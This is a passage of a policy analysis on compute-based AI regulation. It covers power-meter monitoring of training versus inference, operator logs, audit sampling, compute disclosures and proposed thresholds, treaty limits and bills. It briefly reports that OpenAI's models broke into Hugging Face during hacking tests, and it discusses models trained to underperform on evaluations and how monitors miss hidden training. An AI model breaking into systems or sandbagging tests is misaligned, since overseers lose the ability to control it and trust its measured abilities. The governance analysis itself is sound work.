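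The method also depends on honest and complete first recordings. When Kimpson left out the recordings of an idle chip, the software raised an alarm almost all the time the chip was idle. That would at least alert the inspector to the mistake. Other faults made the software miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work.

### Where reinforcement learning blurs the line

A model runs inference when it writes attempts during reinforcement learning, and its power use should look like inference too. If the developer discards nine attempts in ten, writing attempts takes most of the compute. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would then classify most of the reinforcement learning as inference, although the European guidelines count it as training.

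This inference is part of training because the text it produces is later used to train a model. The same applies to customers' conversations if a company later trains a model on them. An inspector can't tell how text was later used by measuring the chips that generated it, and so needs records that follow the data from one job to the next. A treaty that permits inference and restricts training would therefore have to state whether these attempts count as inference or training, and inspectors could not enforce that rule with power meters alone.

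The physical differences between training and inference may also shrink. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, writes that monitors can tell the two apart only while their computational patterns remain distinct, and that doing so may become harder as they converge.

### Cloud customers

Companies that rent out chips know who pays them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A government could require them to verify customers' identities and keep records, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. These records could reveal a large training run, because few customers spend tens of millions of dollars on one job.

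Harmful inference can cost as little as the roughly $1,000 Epoch AI spent on each working attack on Firefox. No cloud provider could identify such a job by the size of the bill. *Beyond Training*, a later study by Ansari, adds that identity checks for training deal with large customers who commit to long jobs, while an inference service handles a huge number of small requests, many from other software.

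Another company also often sits between the cloud provider and the users. Suppose a start-up rents a thousand chips and uses them to run an open-weight model for a million people. The cloud provider's records cover one customer, the start-up, and show how much compute it had access to. They contain nothing about the million users, and without further checks they don't establish whether the chips trained a model or ran one. The loss of privacy falls mainly on businesses, since someone could guess from a customer's bills how fast its product is growing or when it is preparing a new model.

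### What model operators already record

Inference sold to customers is in one respect better documented than training, because the operator has to record every request to charge for it. Ansari examined the May 2026 documentation of four large services: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four identify the account behind a request, count the request's tokens, including reasoning tokens, and limit how much each account can use. Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those on its fourth tier 4,000.

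Operators keep some of the content too. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-detection logs for 30 days and Google stores them for 90. For certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable, Google logs prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. Operators also screen requests or answers for prohibited uses, or offer their customers tools to do so. Anthropic can slow down, suspend or close the accounts of customers who break its rules.

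An operator can therefore read what a customer asked for and connect a series of requests that look harmless one at a time, which a power meter cannot do. This makes inference at least partly visible. A government could build on these practices instead of installing new equipment, even if it had no large training clusters on its territory. Ansari argues that for much of the world, rules on the use of models are the only effective form of AI regulation.

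However, logs contain only what the operator recorded, and a regulator has to trust that they are complete. The operator also doesn't store prompts and answers for some business customers, who have "zero data retention" agreements, so it can screen their requests as they arrive but can't retrieve them later for an investigator.

Giving governments access to logs would also intrude on privacy more than any other method here. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal problems and their marriages, and companies paste in unreleased code. Ansari compares regulatory monitoring of individual requests to communications surveillance, and notes that it's unclear whether existing privacy laws would permit it in the detail that enforcement requires. Regulators could ask for less, such as the number of tokens each account used. That would identify heavy users but not distinguish a security team from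 a group of criminals.

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, no operator keeps such records, screens requests or can suspend the account. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, operators can use logs and screening to control a new hacking ability for only about that long before people can download a model with a similar ability.

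### How ready the tools are

Ansari's *Beyond Training* contains the fullest attempt to judge which of these tools a regulator could use. It lists twenty mechanisms. Six monitor what a model does, seven verify evidence of what it does, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated a mechanism as currently deployable if a major provider already ran a commercial product that could perform its basic function, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

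Fifteen of the twenty met that standard, including token counts, account identification, answer screening and usage limits. Two more, including secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer, could be ready in two to three years. Another two need perhaps five to ten years of research. One of them, mathematical proof that a model performed a computation correctly, still takes far too much computation for large models. Ansari called the last one, measuring the energy each request uses, speculative.

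A commercial product doesn't necessarily give a regulator good evidence. The fifteen include reports of what a model can do in tests, but nobody independent has to confirm the results. The count can also fall when companies withdraw products. For example, OpenAI had set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for the evaluation platform that Ansari cites for the test-reporting mechanism.

Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it, a user, and someone who modifies it through further training. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state.

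None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Three offered partial protection: secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on the model's use of tools, and limits on use. The other 17 were inadequate. Most of the mechanisms operate on a commercial provider's platform, which a government with its own data centres doesn't need. Without hardware inspections, the existing commercial tools would therefore be of little use for a treaty between rival states.

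To test the readiness ratings, a second person independently rated a random seven of the twenty mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.74 when weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, and 0.53 unweighted. Seven ratings are too few for a precise estimate. The check also covered only readiness, so the ratings against adversaries rest on Ansari's judgement, though the reasoning about states with their own data centres is hard to dispute.

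### Checking that declared work took place

An inspector who doesn't trust an operator's records can test some of them. The operator declares the model, input and output for each calculation, and the inspector repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the inspector picks records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record follows the same formula as repeated sampling, with the share of false records in place of the chance of success per try.

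If 1% of the records are false, 500 random checks have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a million is false, the chance is 0.05%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a large training run declared as customer service, because the run would account for many records, but poor at finding one dangerous conversation. Even if the inspector selected that conversation, recomputing it would only confirm that the declared model wrote the answer.

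Inference is easier than training to check by rerunning the computation. An inspector can check each answer separately and, because the full text already exists, can process all its tokens together instead of generating them one by one. To check part of a training run, an inspector needs the model's parameters at the start of that part, the exact data and the settings. Both checks must allow for small mismatches, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results.

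The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to do this without handing an inspector the data. Devices on the network cables of the operator's servers record evidence of what passes through. The inspector keeps only hashes, short codes calculated from the data that would no longer match if anyone changed it. The operator later supplies the original data for a random sample to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and releases only a report in a format both sides have agreed on. Customers' conversations and the model's parameters stay inside the facility, as long as it is as secure as its designers intend.

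*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which defends the same approach, argues that an agreement between rivals would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if a country could blame any anomaly on a malfunction, the threat of detection would deter it less. The paper proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until both can tell whether the anomaly was accidental or deliberate.

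None of these verification tools is ready for use in a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a writer who says he is not an expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to resume permitted work, such as serving customers.

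### Publishing where the compute goes

Companies could also report how they divide their compute and let an outside auditor check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, 17 November 2026) gives a detailed plan for this. It proposes that companies slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. Competitors would have little reason to believe a company that said it had done so unless someone verified it.

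Under the plan, a company logs every job with the chip type, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For inference, it also logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It keeps a transcript unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. It then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. The table shows two example disclosures.

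| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities, including customer inference that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These categories avoid much of the difficulty with reinforcement learning. The attempts a model writes during training count as internal inference, but they are classed under capabilities if they help improve a model. The company therefore has to decide what a job is for, which can be just as hard. For example, an experiment on how models reason might make them both safer and more capable. Under the proposal, such work counts as improving capabilities.

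The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random selection of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

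According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor must establish that the compute they can examine matches the published figures and that there is no other compute. Sampling and logs help with the first but not the second, because a sample can't include a job that nobody recorded. To rule out other compute, the auditor has to check chip counts, power readings and locations, and confirm that the company isn't using someone else's chips.

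Dean and Larsen do not consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. This estimate is for a proposed system, and it depends on the auditor accounting for nearly all the relevant chips, including any outside the company, and on reviewers classifying research correctly. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in the blog version that they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and that they are not very confident in any given detail.

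An error of 6% would be tolerable for some purposes but not for others. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, an audit could confirm that the company had cut its capabilities research from 66% to about 20%. But for a company with as much compute as Colossus 2, 6% equals 90,000 H100s, which is enough to complete a training run above the American threshold in 90 days.

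## What could repair or replace training-compute thresholds?

Legislators and researchers have proposed many repairs, which can be compared by asking five questions. Does the rule take effect before a model can do harm? Can a regulator measure what the rule depends on? Does it cover a model whose ability comes from heavy inference? Who pays for it? Will it still identify the right models in a few years? A fixed training-compute threshold takes effect early, is easy to measure and spares small developers, but it misses gains from inference and becomes less accurate as methods improve.

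### Lowering the line to 10^25

Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by the company was circulating in Congress. It would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier system, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sam McCandlish's disclosure is the best argument for the change. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls below California's threshold but would be well above the bill's, and Anthropic could calculate its training compute as easily as before.

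David Sacks objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he thought some of its ideas would be reasonable if they applied only to frontier companies. If chips keep improving at the rate Heim and Koessler cited, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which now costs about $3 million in chip rental, will cost about $1 million by mid-2030, an amount many start-ups could afford.

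He also argued, in remarks reported by EconoTimes, that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish's statement four days later is a good reply for Anthropic's own models, most of which used less than a tenth of that. The statement doesn't address the cost to small firms, but a revenue test like California's could, because it would spare a start-up that spent $3 million on a training run. Public information about the draft comes largely from Sacks's criticism rather than the text itself, so it is hard to judge how far the bill already protects such companies.

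A lower threshold would also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer could match today's 5 × 10^25 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about 19 months. Lowering the threshold also doesn't address inference, since a developer could still train a model just below the new threshold and run it for longer.

### Adding inference to the line

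Legislators could instead count both kinds of compute. With Ord's rule of thumb, a law might cover any model whose training and inference together amount to 26 effective orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cross that line when someone ran it with about 720 times the usual inference:

24 + 0.7 × log10(720) ≈ 26

Ord expected serious problems with a threshold that combines training and inference compute. Current thresholds regulate dangerous models, but this one would regulate dangerous uses of them. The same parameters could be exempt on one person's computer and regulated on another's, and the developer would not know before release which customers would exceed the threshold. Nobody would count the tokens used by people who downloaded an open-weight model. The law would also have to define "usual" inference, which has changed a great deal since models began to reason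 at length.

His tentative alternative applies only to the model. The law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if post-training had taught it to benefit from heavy inference. A developer can tell before release whether a model has had such training. The rule would cover DeepSeek-R1, whose base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, below both the European and American thresholds.

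Ord himself objects that the rule is more complicated and has fewer bright lines. The hard part is deciding which models have learned to benefit from inference. The amount of reinforcement learning is a poor guide, since Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was trained with less than 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning after learning from another model's chains of thought. A regulator could run each model at low and high effort and compare the scores, but the result would depend on the test. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, more effort nearly tripled Claude Fable 5's score but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

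The rule would also cover far more models today than when Ord proposed it in early 2025, because developers now routinely train models to reason at length. Most new general-purpose models above 10^24 FLOP would probably qualify, so in practice the law would have a single threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Training a model at that threshold costs about $320,000 in chip rental. University groups and small companies can pay that, so the duties would have to be light, such as a notification and a standard set of tests. Legislators would also have to decide who is responsible when one company releases an open-weight model and another trains it to reason.

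### Keeping the number current

A legislature can let another body change the threshold. The European Commission has this power but had not used it by July 2026. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would initially set the threshold at 10^26 operations and let the Commerce Department adjust it by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

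California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* had a more elaborate mechanism. A state agency would have set new compute thresholds by regulation, including one for fine-tuned versions of models the law already covered. The fine-tuning would also have had to cost more than $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing when the work began, and that amount would have risen with inflation. If the agency had issued no regulation by 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did. This is a useful safeguard because the state would still have had its old rule if the agency was slow.

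A cost test moves the line in an unexpected direction. At the rates used so far, a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computation each year, and better methods make each FLOP worth 2.83 times as much. Hence:

yearly growth in what a fixed budget achieves ≈ 1.39 × 2.83 ≈ 3.9-fold

After three years, a developer spending just under the limit could train a model equivalent to one that would have required about 60 times that budget at the start. A cost test therefore works well for singling out the biggest spenders and protecting start-ups, but poorly for catching every model above a given level of danger.

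For that purpose the agency would have to keep lowering the FLOP figure. If the threshold started at 10^26, an eight-month halving time would bring it to about 1.3 × 10^25 after two years. The 95% range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, would put it anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. Because that range is so wide, a formula in the statute could soon be badly wrong, and a regulator that reviewed recent test results each year would do better. The regulator would need to know how much compute went into the models it was comparing, which developers seldom publish. It could also lower the threshold further to allow for inference, if it knew by how much.

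### Treaty limits and their safety margin

The same calculation is more serious for a prohibition. MIRI's governance team has proposed an agreement under which countries would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they knew how to build it safely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and would require declaration, approval and oversight for other training runs above 10^22.

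Such a limit has to sit some distance below the level at which models become dangerous. In orders of magnitude:

remaining margin = log10(dangerous training compute ÷ limit) − gain from inference − gain from better methods

Suppose that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, given ordinary amounts of inference and the methods known when countries sign the treaty. A limit of 10^24 FLOP then leaves a margin of two orders of magnitude. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, about 14 times as many tokens made up for a tenfold cut in training compute, so extra inference could easily use up half the margin. Combining several techniques would use up all of it if they saved the two to three orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible. Better methods would use up one order of magnitude about every 27 months at the central rate, or more slowly if the treaty also held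 back research.

Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that, on three science and mathematics benchmarks, reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. A danger threshold estimated from models built before late 2024 may therefore be about one order of magnitude too high. Part of the reasoning models' gain comes from longer answers, so it overlaps with the allowance for inference, and the two should not simply be added.

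Ruiloba Portilla considers a jump from 10^24 to the equivalent of 10^27 less likely than Ord did, because returns diminish, but he recommends that thresholds allow for some jump. Based on both studies, one to three orders of magnitude seems a reasonable allowance. If the dangerous level is 10^26, that points to a limit between 10^23 and 10^25, before any allowance for better methods. MIRI's figure is in the middle of that range. Ruiloba Portilla also suggests considering model size, because the larger of the two gpt-oss models gained more from inference on hard tasks.

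The limit on post-training would block some ways of making a reasoning model but not others. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. Phi-4-reasoning's took less than a thousandth of the limit, because the model had already been trained on a stronger model's outputs. A developer under the treaty could do the same, since many capable reasoning models are available for anyone to download.

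Low limits are also hard to verify. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes roughly 370 to 860 H100s, and reaching 10^22 takes four to nine, which is about one server. Inspectors couldn't detect a single server from a site's power use, so they would have to account for individual chips. But the low reporting threshold would help against repeated distillation. A developer could keep every model in the series below 10^24 FLOP, but it would need approval for each round above 10^22, so the regulator could see the rounds accumulate.

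All three limits apply to training. Someone who already has a powerful model could still use as much compute to run it as their chips allow, unless the agreement separately restricted inference.

### Testing models with generous budgets

Tests measure the capabilities that training compute only predicts. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that regulators account for inference in those tests, because a provider may test a model with one inference budget and then sell it with a larger one, which makes the results out of date. The paper's abstract directs this criticism at both AI companies' voluntary safety policies and the EU's AI Act.

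Under Caparelli Piochi's proposal, a provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for a single call to the model, then test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. For high-risk uses, it would keep the model's full reasoning and let auditors see it on request. Signed technical specifications and logs would help auditors check the declared budget. He argues that none of this needs a research breakthrough, and that the EU could add it to the code of practice for general-purpose models as technical annexes.

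A budget for each call is too narrow, as his example of a cyberattack agent suggests. The agent's model is below the training threshold and looks safe in a standard test. With tools and hundreds of calls, it can map a target, try attacks and look up newly published flaws. A limit of 100,000 tokens per call still allows 100 million tokens over a thousand calls, the same number of tokens AISI budgeted for each attempt at its simulated network attack. The declared and tested budget should therefore cover a whole task, including parallel attempts. A customer could still split a task across several accounts.

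Caparelli Piochi also writes that an agent's total inference can far exceed the compute used to train its model. This can happen across all the tasks a busy service runs, but a single task uses far less compute than training. He puts DeepSeek-R1's training at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With 37 billion parameters in use for each token, a task of 100 million tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP, so about 470,000 such tasks would match the training compute. A regulator that waited for inference to exceed training would miss the few compute-heavy tasks that matter most.

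#### How large a budget is enough?

One way to choose the budget is to ask what a plausible attacker could spend:

tokens to test ≈ attacker's budget ÷ price per token

Testers can afford large token budgets. At the prices AISI paid for its cyber runs of up to 50 million tokens, ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost about $2,000 on average and at most $12,000. Writing realistic tasks and paying people to examine the results probably costs far more.

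Testers of an open-weight model also have to plan for cheaper inference, because the developer can't withdraw the model. If AI chips keep delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year, the same spending will buy an attacker 3.3 times as much inference from the same model in three years. Testers could use a budget that much larger from the start. They should also report, as AISI does, whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, since a rising score means the test has not reached the model's limit.

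#### What tests need from a threshold

Developers can test a model only once it exists, and testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was measuring their hacking ability. A developer therefore needs secure facilities before testing begins, and training compute is one of the few measures available early enough to trigger a requirement for them.

A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests detecting this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by letting AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. Both methods require extensive access to the company.

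Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that nobody can enforce a budget on an open-weight model, and proposes that its documentation disclose what the model can do with more inference. He also notes that distillation can give a small model a teacher's abilities without extra inference, and suggests that developers disclose where their training data came from. A good capability test would detect the distilled model's abilities anyway, as long as something prompted a regulator to run it. Testing every published model is impractical, so tests work best after a simple first filter. A compute threshold can be that filter, and it can be lower than today's American threshold if crossing it triggers only a brief test.

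The proposal to keep reasoning records is weaker because the reasoning a model writes may not reflect what led to its answer. Caparelli Piochi treats this as an open research problem. The records would still help investigators reconstruct what an agent did.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could also cover companies based on their revenue or research spending. Regulators then wouldn't have to decide which computation belongs to which model. A rule based on total research spending would also count experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, which make up most of developers' spending on research compute. Legislators wouldn't have to revise it whenever developers changed their training methods.

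California, New York and Illinois already combine revenue with compute, and the original FRONTIER Act would similarly increase duties with the developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focuses on "the handful of companies" at the forefront (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The choice of size limit is partly political. California's legislators raised theirs from $100 million to $500 million in annual revenue to meet opponents' concerns. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies such laws should cover among the main choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

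A revenue threshold would miss a company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on research spending would catch that company, but accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research. Owners could also split a business into smaller ones to stay under the threshold, unless the law counted them together. Neither threshold would catch an efficient newcomer or someone who runs a downloaded model.

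Security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting concern how an organisation behaves, so it makes little sense to limit these duties to particular models. If SB 53 applied its reporting duties to every model of a large developer, Anthropic would have the same duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP as for a larger one. The law would still need a broader definition of a serious incident to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Requirements to test before release, by contrast, have to depend on the model, because a large company may release many harmless ones.

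#### Designation by a regulator

The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate an individual model as posing systemic risk without relying on compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission could therefore consider how well a model performs with heavy inference, and could designate a distilled model whose own training took little compute.

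Designation works well as a backstop to a threshold, but it can come too late. The Commission must first learn about the model and gather evidence, and by then the developer may have released it. Companies also find a judgement based on several criteria harder to predict than a number. If the Commission published the tests and inference budgets it would use, its decisions could be easier to predict.

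### Limiting the share of compute for research

Other proposals aim to slow the arrival of dangerous models rather than identify them. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes requiring frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause in AI development.

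Publication makes the safety requirement easier to enforce. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company that used the required share to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to publish the results for its competitors to use. Under the proposal, the minimum share would start at 5% and rise if the arrangement produced useful safety work. Companies could withhold details such as a model's design.

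Inference creates a loophole. A company could sell inference to a customer that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back. It could also train on its ordinary customers' conversations. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. Companies could still stockpile synthetic data before a pause began, and people could find ways to make inference more efficient.

The same percentage also allows more compute at a company with more chips. If a company had as many chips as Colossus 2, five percent of its compute would equal 75,000 H100s, which could be enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The allowance would grow as the company bought more chips, so AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the percentages. Verification also has to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen thought auditors might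 reduce the error in a company's figures to about 6% of its total compute, which is more than the entire research allowance.

The policy would reduce inference used in research but encourage inference for customers, including anyone who wants to run an existing model for a very long time. It therefore complements a rule on what companies may release, but can't replace one.

#### Older models and risk limits

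AI Futures Project also proposes two alternatives that don't depend on counting compute. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would then probably have access to a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Auditors would need to recognise when a model was helping with AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice. The rule would have the most effect if AI was greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that this will happen would have less reason to oppose it.

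In the other, which the authors consider the ideal system if governments can run it well, outside experts would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit. Their illustration is about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total would be

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

which is close to the 40% that the authors use in their example of what regulation might achieve, compared with 75% without it. They point out that aviation regulators accept a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk limit could take account of inference, theft and weak safeguards together. But it depends entirely on the judgement of the assessors, whom companies would pressure and a government could misuse against a company it disliked.

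### What legislators are proposing

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and give the government power to block dangerous models.

The bills' powers are clearer than their scope. According to Restrepo, who relies on a summary from the sponsors rather than the bill's text, the July version of the FRONTIER Act set a threshold of 10^26 operations. At that level, its model-based duties would not apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Representative Lori Trahan released a revised version in November, which Hashim and colleagues say also covers catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Without the revised text, it is unclear whether the bill keeps the same threshold.

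Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. His announcement, which Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, refers to "the most advanced" AI development, which is not a legal definition. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't explain how either bill defines the models it covers, so it is unclear without the text of the bills whether they rely on training compute.

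The SAFE AI Act is the bill most relevant to inference. It would let regulators require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. Compute is an obvious input to limit, and the limit could include inference used in research. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. In that time, at the central rate, better methods would cut the compute needed for a given performance almost fivefold.

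California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations from a panel of experts, who want the state to set "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow". Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The official list includes no compute threshold for any of these measures. A law that covered all AI companies would reach small developers and modified open-weight models, but Sacks's objection would apply to it much more strongly unless it kept small firms' duties light.

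The panel also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports. Much of that compute is inference, so this would bring American law closer to measuring inference than any current threshold does. Its other recommendations are to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, license auditors, and consider having state officials assign them to companies. An employee of METR, which evaluates models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

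Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. Hashim and colleagues think a limit on the share of compute for research could pass early in 2027. New California laws usually take effect the following January. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that a faster start would need an urgent bill passed by a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers.

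The table compares the main options by the five questions.

| Option | Before harm? | Measurable? | Catches gains from inference? | Main burden | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold of 10^25 | Yes | Easily | Only if training is above the line | Small firms, unless exempt | Quickly |
| Ord's two-part rule | Yes | Partly | Yes, above 10^24 | Many small developers | Quickly |
| Regular updating | Yes | If developers disclose compute | Only through a lower line | Depends on the line | Slowly, if the agency acts |
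| MIRI's treaty limits | Yes | Hard at 10^22 | Only through the safety margin | Everyone training above the limits | Margin shrinks |
| Tests at large budgets | Before release, but after training | Yes, with good tests | Yes | Developers and testers | Slowly, with new tests |
| Company size | Yes | Easily | At large companies | Large companies | Misses cheaper newcomers |
| EU designation | Often after release | By judgement | Yes | Designated developers | Slowly |
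| Limits on research compute | Delays it | Hard | Inside research only | Frontier companies | Needs regular adjustment |
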